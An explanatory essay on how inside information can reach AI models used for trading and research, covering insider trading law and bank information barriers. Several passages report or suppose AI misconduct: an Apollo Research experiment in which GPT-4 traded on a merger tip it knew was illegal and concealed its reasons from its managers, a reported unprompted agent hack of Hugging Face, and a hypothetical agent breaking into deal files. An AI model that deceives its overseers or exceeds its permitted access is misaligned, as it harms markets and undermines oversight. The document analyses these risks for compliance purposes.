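# Inside information in AI models used for trading and market analysis

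## What inside information is and where a model can hold it

Inside information is a fact that its holders have not yet broadly disclosed and that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade. American lawyers call it material nonpublic information, or MNPI. Investment banks, brokers and fund managers receive a lot of it in ordinary business, because clients tell them about planned takeovers, unannounced earnings and large pending orders. Many of these firms also trade, or publish research that others trade on. The law forbids trading on inside information, so for decades firms have had to keep some employees from learning what their colleagues know.

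Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text on request, are now used on both sides of that divide. Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*, ranks financial firms among the most aggressive corporate adopters of AI in the United States. Major banks have begun using autonomous systems in trading, treasury and wealth management, as Almazora reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026). For the advisory side, OpenAI launched a product in September 2026 that connects data from firms such as PitchBook to its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Lucy's *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs largely limits AI coding tools to engineers and quantitative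 specialists, while other banks set different limits.

### A secret bid at 52 dollars

Suppose a bank advises a company that is preparing a secret bid for a listed competitor. The competitor's shares trade at 40 dollars, and the bidder intends to offer 52, a 30 percent premium. Someone on the deal team writes a memo with the target's name, the offer price and the timetable, and saves it on a shared drive. The bankers on the deal are allowed to read the memo, but the bank's traders are not. Both groups use the same AI research assistant.

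The memo is worth money to anyone who can act on it early. A trader who buys 100,000 shares at 40 and sells them close to 52 after the announcement makes nearly 1.2 million dollars, and the investors who sold at 40 miss that gain.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) uses the courts' test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to invest, or would significantly change the total mix of information available. The SEC lists mergers and tender offers among the events that firms should review carefully, but it does not treat any category as material in every case. A firm offer at a 30 percent premium is clearly material, while a first exploratory lunch between two chief executives is harder to judge. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation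 (2024), the information must be precise and its publication must be likely to move the price significantly, and an intermediate step in a long process can qualify by itself. A note recording that the bidder's board has approved talks could therefore be inside information in the EU before anyone has settled on a price of 52 dollars.

A takeover bid is nonpublic as long as investors generally cannot learn of it, even if forty bankers have read a memo describing it. Once the bidder announces the offer on a newswire, the memo's description of the bid is no longer inside information. The status of a fact can therefore change while the document, and any model trained on it, stays the same.

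The third ingredient is a duty of confidence. SEC Rule 10b5-1 (eCFR, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, 2026) covers trades that breach a duty of trust owed to the security's issuer, its shareholders or whoever supplied the information. The bank owes such a duty to the bidder. An analyst who has no contact with the deal owes no such duty, and may work out from public filings and industry data that the competitor is a likely target. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a July 2026 memorandum by Michael, Griswold and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, points out that language models amplify this kind of work because they find patterns across large and disparate data sets. So when an assistant calls a company a probable takeover target, a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether the assistant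 inferred this from public information or got it from the memo.

The bank breaks no law by holding the memo. A bidder cannot arrange financing or set a price without telling its advisers. The SEC accepts that companies may share secrets with outsiders for legitimate business purposes if those outsiders are obliged to keep them confidential, and it names investment bankers, lawyers and accountants as typical "temporary insiders". The European Union likewise lets those conducting a takeover use inside information to carry it out, but not to build up a stake in the target beforehand.

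The memo also doesn't automatically stop the rest of the bank from trading. Under Rule 10b5-1, a firm has a defence if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the fact and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent misuse. The European Union has a similar provision, which also covers any other natural person who may have influenced the decision. Firms therefore build information barriers, which are rules, permissions and physical or technical separation that keep the deal team's knowledge away from the trading desk. Both provisions depend on what human beings knew, but the shared assistant is not a human being and serves people on both sides of the barrier.

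### How a language model works

To train a language model, software cuts text into short pieces. The model predicts each piece from those before it, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right answer more probable. These numbers, called weights, store whatever the model has learned, and a large model has many billions of them. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model learns from enormous quantities of unlabelled web pages, digitized books and computer code. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses. In a further stage, people judge the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first model further.

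Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of documents, and a bank can do it too. It might fine-tune an assistant on ten years of its own research notes so that the assistant writes drafts in the house style. As before, the model predicts the documents piece by piece, and its weights shift.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and producing an answer does not change them. A model in use works on its context, which is all the text it receives when it answers, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, pasted documents and earlier exchanges in the conversation. If a banker pastes the memo into one conversation and then closes that conversation, the next one starts without the memo unless other software has kept a copy.

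Few employees want to paste in documents by hand, so firms connect the model to a search system, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system compares the user's question with an index of stored documents and adds the best-matching passages to the model's context. The model then uses those passages to write its answer. Unless someone has restricted the search, it can return anything in the index.

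An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, gives an example with two tools, one that returns a share price and one that places an order on Nasdaq. A client asks for the price of Tesla shares and wants to buy 300 of them at a limit price of $399.99 if the price is below $400. Shen gave this request to Google's Gemini, which broke it into steps and named the tool for each. In a live system, software would carry out each call, add the result to the model's context and let the model continue until the order was placed. Many agents also write notes to a file and reload them in later sessions.

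### Weights and context

The bid can therefore be in two places. In the weights, no single number represents "52 dollars". The numbers that help to produce it also help to produce many unrelated sentences, which is one reason a fact is hard to remove after training. Nobody can search a file of weights for the target's name as they would search a folder. Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, a law firm's commentary, raises two further difficulties: models keep no record of which training documents shaped a given output, and they can retain patterns from confidential data months after the data has gone stale. The commentary makes a legal argument and reports no measurements, and a document's presence in the training set does not guarantee memorization, meaning that the model can later reproduce or use what the document contained. But all users of a model ordinarily share one set of weights, so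 blocking a trader's access to the deal folder does not stop information in the weights from affecting the trader's answer.

The bid is readable text while it is in the context, so the bank can save the full context behind every answer, search it for the names of companies in live deals, and stop a passage before it reaches the model. It can also give the banker and the trader different contexts while both use the same model. These controls take deliberate effort, so Michael and colleagues advise firms to ask, before they connect an AI tool to nonpublic data, which sources it can reach and whether compliance staff can review its logged outputs. A log can establish that the memo was in the context when the model answered, but not that the memo changed the answer. Saving conversations can also create a risk, because if the bank later uses them for fine-tuning, the bid moves from the context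 into the weights.

Contamination is the presence of inside information in a model's weights or context when the model informs trades that the information should not influence. If a banker working on a takeover bid asks an assistant to check the arithmetic in a memo about it, the bid is in the model's context, but this is not contamination because the model is not informing any such trades.

### Four routes from the memo to a trade

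The memo can reach the trading desk through the assistant in at least four ways.

1. The bank fine-tunes the assistant on internal files, and whoever gathers the files includes the shared drive. No one need open the memo again. A week later a trader asks what the target is worth, and the answer comes from weights that the memo helped to set.

2. The assistant retrieves the memo. Shen constructs a scenario very close to this one, in which a sales trader asks an internal tool to summarize the bank's recent activity in a listed stock. The reply gives the average daily trading volume from customers and then adds that the mergers team expects to sign the company's acquisition the following Wednesday.

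3. An agent carries the bid over in its stored notes. It helps the deal team in the morning, saves a summary, and loads the summary in the afternoon while it works for the desk. Michael and colleagues warn of "cross-deal contamination" where agents feed material from several active matters into a shared knowledge base, from which a model can retrieve confidential points or infer connections between deals.

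4. The bid enters an outside vendor's training data. Gesmer considers a vendor that trains one model on sensitive trading data from several client firms; a deal memo could travel the same way, and end up informing trades at a firm that has never dealt with the bidder.

Employees can give inside information to an AI vendor without any decision by the bank. Manabat cites research by CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance in which 38 percent of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools, and an IBM-sponsored study in which only 22 percent of American office workers relied exclusively on tools from their employer. Neither figure is specific to inside information, and whether a pasted memo reaches a training set depends on the vendor's terms.

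A retrieval system connected to a law firm's deal files could give their contents to a trader who had asked an innocent question. In a similar case involving people, prosecutors allege that a lawyer looked for such files himself and passed on what he found. *Thirty Individuals Charged in Global Insider Trading Scheme*, a May 2026 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, describes charges over trading ahead of nearly 30 mergers and acquisitions. Prosecutors allege that in June 2022 the corporate lawyer, then on leave, used his firm's document system to view files on a possible acquisition of iRobot, a deal he did not work on, and that an alleged co-conspirator bought iRobot securities about nine days later. The defendants are presumed innocent.

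### Unwitting influence and recognized tips

Once the bid is in the model, it might affect a trade without anyone noticing. Imagine that the assistant would have valued the target at 42 dollars, but after fine-tuning on the memo it gives 49 and supports the figure with public data on profit margins. The answer never mentions a bid, so the trader is persuaded and buys with no reason to suspect one. Experiments can test whether remembered facts shift a model's forecasts in this way.

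A model can also recognize that a tip is inside information and trade on it anyway. Manabat recounts an experiment in which Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research had GPT-4, a long-superseded OpenAI model, manage a simulated stock portfolio under pressure to improve results. A colleague then told it about a coming merger and warned that trading on the news was not permitted. In some runs the model bought the shares and hid the reason from its managers, although its written reasoning usually acknowledged that the trade was illegal. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke misconduct. They also knew which stock to watch because they had planted the tip, an advantage Manabat notes a real supervisor would not have.

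The two cases call for different defences. A model can follow an instruction never to trade on inside information when the context contains an obvious tip, but the instruction does little about a valuation that has drifted upward for reasons that appear nowhere in the text.

As of July 2026, Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case on insider trading by or through an AI model. Manabat, writing in May, found no known real-world example of a misaligned model's conduct leading to insider trading. This lack of known cases is weak evidence about how often contamination occurs. Prosecutors in the law-firm case could point to document access and coded messages between defendants. A trade based on a contaminated valuation would leave no such messages, and an investigator could trace it only if the bank had kept records of what went into the model.

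## When a trade informed by a model breaks insider trading law

Congress has never defined insider trading by statute. Manabat traces the American prohibition to Rule 10b-5, a short ban on securities fraud that SEC commissioners drafted in 1942 and that does not mention insider trading. The SEC and the courts developed the prohibition case by case. According to Michael and colleagues, the government must now show that someone bought or sold securities on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with scienter. Scienter, the guilty state of mind required for securities fraud, means intent or knowledge, and many courts also accept recklessness.

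Manabat found no statute or SEC rule on insider trading written for AI, so a court would have to apply these elements unchanged to the memo and the assistant. One example is the trader who has never heard of the bid and buys 100,000 shares at 40 dollars because the fine-tuned assistant values the target at 49 dollars instead of 42.

### The purchase, the information and the duty

The purchase is easy to establish from the bank's trading records. But a desk can also profit from the memo without trading. Suppose it already owned 100,000 shares and meant to sell them at 41, but the trader decided to wait because of the figure of 49. Once the bid lifts the price close to 52, the desk is nearly 1.1 million dollars better off. Michael and colleagues note that a decision to keep holding is generally not insider trading. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation also forbids people to use inside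 information to cancel or amend an order placed before they had it. A trader who learned of the bid and withdrew a standing order to sell at 41 could therefore break the European rule without breaking the American one.

The assistant's $49 estimate is harder to classify as inside information than the memo is, because it contains no reference to a bid and analysts produce such estimates every day. A prosecutor would have to trace the trade back through the estimate to the memo.

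American law has two main theories of insider trading, which differ in whose trust the trader betrays. Under the classical theory, a company's insiders owe a duty to its shareholders and must disclose what they know or refrain from trading. This theory does not cover the bank, which works for the bidder and owes no such duty to the target's shareholders. The Supreme Court has rejected the idea that everyone in the market owes a duty to everyone else.

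The misappropriation theory does fit the running example. The Supreme Court adopted it in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a similar case. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was considering a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He did not work on the deal and owed Pillsbury no duty, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options before the bid. The Court held that a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. In the running example, the source is the bidder. Michael and colleagues point out that confidentiality agreements sometimes forbid any use of deal information for financial benefit, so fine-tuning the assistant on the memo could break a promise to the bidder even before anyone trades.

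SEC Rule 14e-3 applies if the bidder plans a tender offer, in which it offers to buy shares directly from the target's shareholders. Once the bidder has taken substantial steps towards the offer, the rule generally forbids anyone who has material information about the offer from trading if they know, or have reason to know, that the information is nonpublic and came from either company or their advisers. Under this rule, the government does not have to prove a breach of duty.

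### "On the basis of"

American appeals courts disagree about whether a trader must use inside information to break the law or only possess it while trading. Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, trace the split to three cases from the 1990s. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the defendant argued that public information had led him to the stocks he bought. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, held that the government needed to prove only "knowing possession" of the inside information. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit required proof of use, but it inferred use whenever an insider traded while holding the information, unless the insider rebutted the inference. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also required proof of use in *United States v. Smith* (1998), but did not let prosecutors rely on the inference because the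 case was criminal.

The SEC tried to end the disagreement in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1(b), under which a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the person trading was aware of it at the time. Axelrod and Engelmyer find that courts have followed the rule inconsistently. Decisions in the Eighth Circuit in 2008 and the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 still required proof that the trader used the information, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

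Whether a trade counts as made on the basis of inside information can depend on which of the two standards applies. Suppose the assistant has learned nothing from the memo but can search the bank's files. On Monday it finds only public documents and values the target at 47 dollars, and the trader drafts an order for 100,000 shares. On Tuesday its search reaches the deal folder, and the last line of its answer mentions the bid. The trader reads that line and sends Monday's order unchanged. Under the knowing-possession standard in New York, the trade is on the basis of the memo because the trader knew of the bid when buying. In a criminal trial in California, prosecutors would have to prove that the trader used the bid, and Monday's draft is good evidence that the trader did not. In a civil case in Florida, the court would start by inferring use, and the trader would offer the draft to rebut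 that inference.

The European regulation forbids anyone with inside information to use it in a trade. This resembles the Ninth Circuit's standard, but European law presumes that anyone who trades while holding inside information has used it. The European Court of Justice established this presumption in *Spector Photo Group* (2009), under an earlier directive, and the regulation's preamble keeps it. The trader may rebut it, so the burden of proof is roughly the same as under *Adler*.

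### Awareness of a fact in the weights

The trader who relied on the fine-tuned assistant had no such line to read. If the bank trained a second copy of the assistant without the memo and that copy valued the target at 42 dollars, the comparison would suggest that the memo had caused the purchase. But under *Adler* and *Smith*, causation does not replace knowledge, so the use standard would not catch a trade that the awareness standard misses. The courts in those cases were dealing with people accused of trading on secrets they knew, and required the government to prove use in addition to knowledge.

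Someone at the bank did know about the bid. The test under Rule 10b5-1 is whether "the person making the purchase or sale" was aware of the inside information, and a firm can be a person in law. If the law treated a bank as knowing everything its employees know, the bank could hardly trade while advising on takeovers. Michael and colleagues say that a court may sometimes attribute to a firm what employees learn within their responsibilities, but that the firm does not automatically know everything they know. The rule's defence for firms with information barriers is based on the same idea.

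The engineer who assembled the training files is a harder case. Suppose she knew that the shared drive held deal documents but opened none of them. She was aware that the model had probably learned secrets about some companies, but not that anyone was bidding for this one. The rule refers to awareness of the information itself, so on a strict reading she lacked the required awareness. A court might still treat a deliberate decision not to look as knowledge.

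Traders' ignorance of a paper record normally rules out a violation, because an unread memo cannot influence a trade. But a memo in a model's training data can influence a trade even if no employee on the trading side knows about it, and no court has yet said whether that counts as being "aware" of the memo.

### Scienter in the people around the model

Michael and colleagues argue that the SEC could look for a guilty mind in the employees who designed, deployed or supervised the model, rather than in the model itself. The question would be whether those employees knew, or consciously avoided knowing, that the model could use inside information in breach of a duty. Investigators would ask how the firm approved its data sources, whether anyone knew what those sources contained, how permissions worked and whether a person reviewed the outputs.

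At the bank, much would depend on emails sent before the trade. If the engineer who copied the drive honestly believed that someone had already removed the deal folders, her mistake would be ordinary carelessness, which is not scienter. If a colleague warned that the drive contained live deals, and a manager still approved using it to train an assistant that the trading desk used every day, the SEC could argue that the manager was at least reckless. It is unclear whether the manager would also have to know that the files concerned this particular target.

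The weakness of this approach is the distance between the manager's decision and the trade. In a typical case, someone who knows a secret either trades on it or passes it to a person who does. Here, a manager approves a data set in March, and in June a stranger buys shares without knowing why the valuation is so high. The law on tipping is only partly analogous. Michael and colleagues explain that in the Second Circuit, a tipper must understand that disclosure would violate a confidence. A manager who had read the warning would understand that. But a tipper must normally also gain some personal benefit, which is hard to find in a decision about training data.

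Axelrod and Engelmyer think AI could help defendants. They imagine someone who learns a secret about a company, asks an AI tool about its stock, receives a detailed case for buying and later cites that analysis as the reason for the trade. They concede that a defendant could have done much the same with Google searches ten years ago, but say AI makes it far easier to produce a coherent investment thesis. This defence is strongest where the government must prove that the defendant used the secret, and does little where the government need only prove that the defendant knowingly possessed it. They believe it may still be enough to create reasonable doubt under either standard. They add that courts may now give Rule 10b5-1 less weight because the Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

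The records that support this defence can also undermine it. A log showing that the trader first asked about the stock ten minutes after hearing of the bid would help the prosecution. The defence also depends on the AI analysis being independent of the inside information. If the bank fine-tuned the assistant on the memo, a trader who claims to have relied on the assistant is citing an analysis that the memo helped to produce.

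A harder problem arises when no person knew or intended anything. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, asks how regulators could respond to a similar incident in those markets, and whether anything can substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. He had written in June that liability "rests on the ability to attribute conduct to human actors", in an article quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*. An agent can plan and act for long periods without direction at each step, so it is difficult to say who decided what, and why. Davis Polk also quotes him on the same difficulty in market manipulation, where he says the doctrine assumes an actor who intends to mislead the market.

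The approach of Michael and colleagues works best when people have given the agent both the secret and the power to trade. Suppose instead that the bank tells a trading agent to improve returns and gives it no access to deal files, but the agent breaks into the folder, reads the memo and buys the target's shares. If nobody at the bank knew or recklessly allowed it, the trade resembles theft of a secret, but scienter is missing. Lawmakers could make firms liable for negligence, or for any such trade regardless of fault. Liability regardless of fault would give firms the strongest reason to restrict their agents, but it would also punish a bank that took reasonable precautions. The law already requires firms to maintain reasonable policies against misuse of inside information, and they can breach this duty even if no one trades.

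### The mosaic theory and its limits

The mosaic theory, which protects conclusions drawn from legitimate pieces of information, has some support from the Supreme Court. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Court called it "commonplace for analysts to ferret out and analyze information", including by questioning company officers. Michael and colleagues explain that the pieces may be nonpublic, as card-spending data often is, if they are not material and carry no restriction that would make trading improper. An assistant that combines the target's filings with satellite images of its car parks and a paid feed of card transactions is doing ordinary research, even if it correctly predicts a takeover.

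The mosaic theory defence is weak if any one piece of information in the memo is both material and nonpublic, even if the memo also includes 500 public documents. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that several well-known defendants argued this defence without success, including Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund Galleon.

A bank that relies on the theory needs to show which pieces of information went into the analysis. A saved copy of the assistant's context can show which documents it retrieved, but not what it learned in fine-tuning.

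### Shadow trading

Confidential information about one company can also help someone trade another company's shares. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer-drug company Medivation, received an email from his chief executive indicating that Pfizer would probably soon buy the company. Seven minutes later he bought call options on Incyte, another drug company. Call options gain value when the share price rises. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (Wilson, MacKay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Incyte rose 7.7 percent when the deal became public and that Panuwat made about $107,000. The SEC called this "shadow trading" and argued that the two companies were economically linked, so news about Medivation was material to Incyte.

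A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024, giving the SEC its first victory on the shadow trading theory (*Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*, The Regulatory Review). The judge denied a new trial and fined him three times his profits (Baker and Erroll, 2024, *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*). Panuwat appealed, and at oral argument on June 11, 2026, he said that Medivation's own policies had permitted the trades (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Pharma Exec Fights SEC 'Shadow Trading' Win At 9th Circ*). The Ninth Circuit had not ruled as of August 2026.

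If the verdict stands, the memo could taint trades in more than one stock. An assistant with information about a bid at a 30 percent premium might also raise its valuations of the target's rivals. To stop the resulting trades, the bank would have to decide which rivals are close enough to the target and add them to its restricted list, which covers securities in which it limits trading or research because it has, or may have, inside information.

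Wilson and colleagues tested whether a language model could make that choice from public filings. They collected 30 acquisitions announced between 2013 and 2023, ten in biopharmaceuticals and five each in consumer staples, technology, finance and the car industry. For each deal, they gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the section of the target's last annual report in which management discusses results and prospects, and asked it to name ten similar listed companies. In a separate step, the model read the same section of those companies' reports and scored each company's similarity to the target from 0 to 1. Overlap in products and technology made up 40 percent of the score, and financial stage and exposure to risks made up 30 percent each.

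The researchers then measured how each company's shares moved on announcement day, after subtracting the return of a fund that tracked its sector. If investors treat similar companies as linked, those with higher scores should have gained more. The researchers compared the ranking by score with the ranking by return, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across 217 observations it was 0.07, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.37). The average correlation per deal was 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.18. When the researchers judged each deal separately, 14 supported the theory, 12 contradicted it and 4 were mixed.

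In the Medivation deal, the model ranked Incyte third, and Incyte beat its sector by about 5 percent. Puma Biotechnology, which the model ranked ninth, gained even more. The result is also weak evidence of the model's skill because the press has covered Panuwat's case widely since 2021, and the model may have drawn on that coverage from its training data.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the assumption that an insider can tell in advance which stocks are off limits. That is a fair challenge to the SEC's theory, but the experiment tested only one model and scored each company once. The researchers did not compare the model with simpler methods, such as taking every company in the same industry, so they cannot tell whether the filings lack the relevant links, the model failed to find them, or one-day price movements are too noisy to reveal them. They also did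 not test an assistant that had inside information and could analyze how rivals' shares had reacted to earlier bids. The bank should not rely on this method alone to extend its restricted list.

### Senator Reed's bill

Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, wants to replace this case law with a statutory definition. American Banker's *Reed bill seeks clearer federal insider trading rules* quotes his complaint that courts have created "an unnecessarily complex, inconsistent and uncertain legal standard". His Insider Trading Prohibition Act would add Section 16A to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. According to PRIA's online summary, *Insider Trading Prohibition Act*, the bill would cover anyone who trades, or causes trading, while aware that information is material, nonpublic and wrongfully obtained, or while recklessly disregarding that fact. Wrongful means would include theft,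 hacking, misappropriation and breach of a fiduciary duty for personal benefit.

The bill would probably move the law towards the awareness standard. An earlier version, the *Insider Trading Prohibition Act* from the 2021–2022 U.S. Congress, applied to trading "while aware of" inside information. But the statement from Reed's office on the new bill still uses the phrase "on the basis of", which could leave defendants some room to argue about whether they used the information.

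In the case of the fine-tuned assistant, the bill's wording on recklessness and causing trades may matter most. It could make it easier to hold liable the manager who approved the training data despite a warning, since that manager arguably caused the purchase without placing an order. The ban would still not cover the trader who knew nothing, or a bank whose agent stole the memo without any recklessness by its staff. Reed says he does not intend to restrict trading on information people develop independently from public sources, which would protect honest mosaic research. The bill also exempts trades that comply with Rule 10b5-1, so the existing defence for firms with information barriers would probably survive.

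Reed introduced the bill with four other Democrats on August 6, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (U.S. Congress, *Insider Trading Prohibition Act*, 2026). PRIA lists no roll-call votes on it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, and a senator would then have to introduce it again.

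## Information barriers in firms and the duties behind them

Sacks and Blau (2025) explain in *Investment Banking Compliance* that firms first built information barriers mainly to control the information their investment bankers gained from advising on deals. Firms designed these procedures for people, decades before a banker and a trader could use the same AI assistant.

### How a conventional barrier works

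Banks divide their staff into a private side and a public side. The deal team is on the private side, where employees may receive clients' secrets. Traders, salespeople and research analysts are on the public side and should work only from public information. A compliance group, usually called the control room, tracks live deals. A few senior executives are "above the wall" because their jobs cover both sides.

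When the bank takes on the bidder as a client, a banker gives the control room the names of both companies and of everyone on the deal team. The control room then adds the target to its watch list. CertFuel's study guide *Information Barriers and Watch / Restricted Lists* explains that firms use a watch list for confidential surveillance and a restricted list to tell employees about specific limits on what they may do. The traders can keep dealing in the target's shares without knowing that compliance staff are watching those trades. If the bank barred several hundred traders from the stock on the day the bankers wrote the memo, the traders could guess that a deal was coming. Banks therefore often wait until a deal is public before adding the company to the restricted list.

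Only the deal team can open the folder that contains the memo. The bankers work behind a door that opens only with a key card, and the bank's systems log who opens which files.

Sometimes the deal team needs help from the public side, perhaps from an analyst who knows the target's industry. The control room can bring that analyst "over the wall". It warns her that she is about to receive inside information and records her name, the time and the reason. She then stops publishing on the target until the information is public or stale.

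European law sets out a similar procedure for outsiders. Suppose the bank wants to ask a large shareholder of the target whether it would sell at 52 dollars. Under Article 11 of the Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014), the bank can protect itself from a charge of unlawful disclosure by first getting the shareholder's consent to receive inside information. It must also warn the shareholder not to trade on the information, change existing orders because of it or pass it on. The bank records what it disclosed, to whom and when, and keeps the record for at least five years.

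The last step is surveillance. Compliance staff check trades by the firm and its employees against the watch list. If the trading desk buys 100,000 shares of the target, compliance staff ask why and search emails, calls and door records for contact with the deal team.

Inside information leaked through these barriers even when only people were involved. In 2012, SEC staff reported on examinations of broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. Proskauer's *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* puts the number of firms examined at 19. The SEC (2012) found a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between groups that held inside information and groups that could profit from it. At some firms, a senior executive faced few if any restrictions on seeing one unit's confidential information while overseeing another unit that might trade on it. Some firms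 did monitor which employees had opened electronic sources of confidential information.

### What a barrier assumes about people

Each step depends on something that is usually true of an employee and may not be true of a model that both sides share.

| Step | Assumption about people | What changes with a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public sides | Each employee works on one side | The same model answers bankers and traders |
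| Locked folders | A memo cannot influence someone who never opens it | After fine-tuning on the memo, the model can pass on its influence to traders who have never seen it |
| Bringing someone over the wall | The control room can name the person, warn her and keep her off public-side work | A warning in one conversation does not reach the next, and all users share the weights |
| Access logs | Each entry connects one person with one document | An entry may name only the assistant's account, or record one bulk copy of the whole drive |
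| Restricted list | Employees who know of a restriction will obey it | The bank can still block orders in the target, but the model may also have raised its valuations of rivals |
| Surveillance | A suspicious trade leads back to contact between people | Compliance staff can still spot the trade, but they may find no contact |

The restricted list and the watch list remain the most effective barriers when a model has absorbed inside information, because they apply to securities rather than people. The restricted list blocks a purchase of the target in the order system whether the trader got the idea from a banker, a newspaper or a contaminated model. The watch list still flags the desk's purchase, but compliance staff may wrongly clear it unless they ask which documents the bank used to train the model.

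Models also have an advantage over employees, since a bank can run separate copies of one model for its two sides and erase the context after each conversation. Michael and colleagues suggest that firms extend traditional barriers to their AI systems. Firms would separate data by deal team, issuer or contractual restriction, and require approval before a model uses sensitive data for research or trading. They regard an instruction not to trade as useful but possibly insufficient on its own.

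### Duties that apply even if nobody trades

Until 1988 the SEC mainly had to catch people who traded on inside information. In November of that year, after several insider trading scandals, Congress passed a law that made barriers a duty in themselves. The provision, now section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, requires every registered broker or dealer to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies. These must be reasonably designed, given the nature of its business, to prevent the firm or anyone associated with it from misusing inside information. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act, in the U.S. Code's *Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information*, imposes almost the same duty on investment advisers, which include many fund managers.

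Sacks and Blau note that the SEC can seek sanctions over inadequate policies even if no one has made an illegal trade, and they cite a 2008 settlement with Chanin Capital as an example. The statute does not list the procedures a firm must have, but a congressional report on the 1988 law gave examples, including restricting access to sensitive files, training employees and monitoring trades. A bank that does all of this for its employees but gives its AI assistant unrestricted access to the shared drive has not restricted access to sensitive files for a system that reads them often.

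The standard is reasonableness, which Michael and colleagues say courts judge partly by prevailing industry practice. That practice is still developing for AI tools, so there is no agreed checklist. A firm should be able to show that it designed, tested and enforced controls suited to its business, technology and data, but it need not be perfect or answer for every control that fails. The SEC may question those controls if an AI tool could access inside information and misuse was foreseeable, even if no improper trade occurred.

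The bank has one argument under Section 15(g), which concerns misuse "in violation of" securities law. If a trader who unknowingly follows a contaminated valuation commits no violation, the bank could say it had no duty to prevent that trade. But a model trained on the memo might also reveal the bid in its output, and a trader who then bought the shares would be aware of it. The bank needs controls against such disclosure, and the most obvious one, keeping the memo out of the training data, would also prevent the contaminated valuation. The bank's argument would be stronger if it could show that the model influenced valuations but could never reveal the bid.

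The SEC could settle such questions by rule, since both statutes direct it to adopt specific requirements when it considers them necessary. Sacks and Blau write that in 1990 the SEC's staff made general observations about adequate barriers and concluded that the industry's self-regulatory organizations were best placed to test firms' procedures and develop improvements.

### The barrier defences when a model helps decide

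If the bank is accused of insider trading, its barrier supports the defence in Rule 10b5-1(c)(2). The rule, as published by eCFR, requires the bank to show that the person who decided to trade did not know about the bid and that the bank had reasonable policies to prevent misuse of inside information. Those policies may restrict trading in the security or keep decision-makers from learning the information.

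The bank meets the first condition because the trader who relied on the fine-tuned assistant's valuation had never heard of the bid. Whether it meets the second depends on how it prepared the training data. If the bank removed its deal folders, checked the remaining files and missed one misfiled memo, it has a good case that its policies were reasonable. Its case is poor if it copied the whole drive without looking, although it could still argue that its policies kept the trader ignorant, which is all the rule expressly describes. If the assistant's answer mentions the bid and the trader reads it before buying, the bank loses this defence however good its policies were.

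When an agent places orders by itself, the bank may be unable to name any individual who made the investment decision. The bank could argue that no individual was aware of the bid. The SEC could reply that the bank has to show that an actual person was unaware of it, or that the decision-maker was the manager who set the agent's goals and limits, in which case the defence would depend on what that manager knew.

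The rule also protects trades under a written plan that someone adopted before learning the inside information, and the plan may use a computer program to set amounts, prices and dates. Few trading desks could work under the conditions for such a plan, even if the bank froze a trading model before taking on the bidder as a client. The bank would have to wait 30 days after adopting the plan before trading under it, and could generally have only one plan at a time for an issuer's securities. Changing the amount, price or timing of a trade would end the plan.

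Article 9(1) of the European regulation is stricter in two respects. The bank's arrangements must "effectively ensure" that no natural person who made or may have influenced the decision possessed the inside information. If an engineer read the memo while preparing the training files, she may have influenced the purchase through the assistant's valuation, even if she never met the trader. The bank would then struggle to use the defence.

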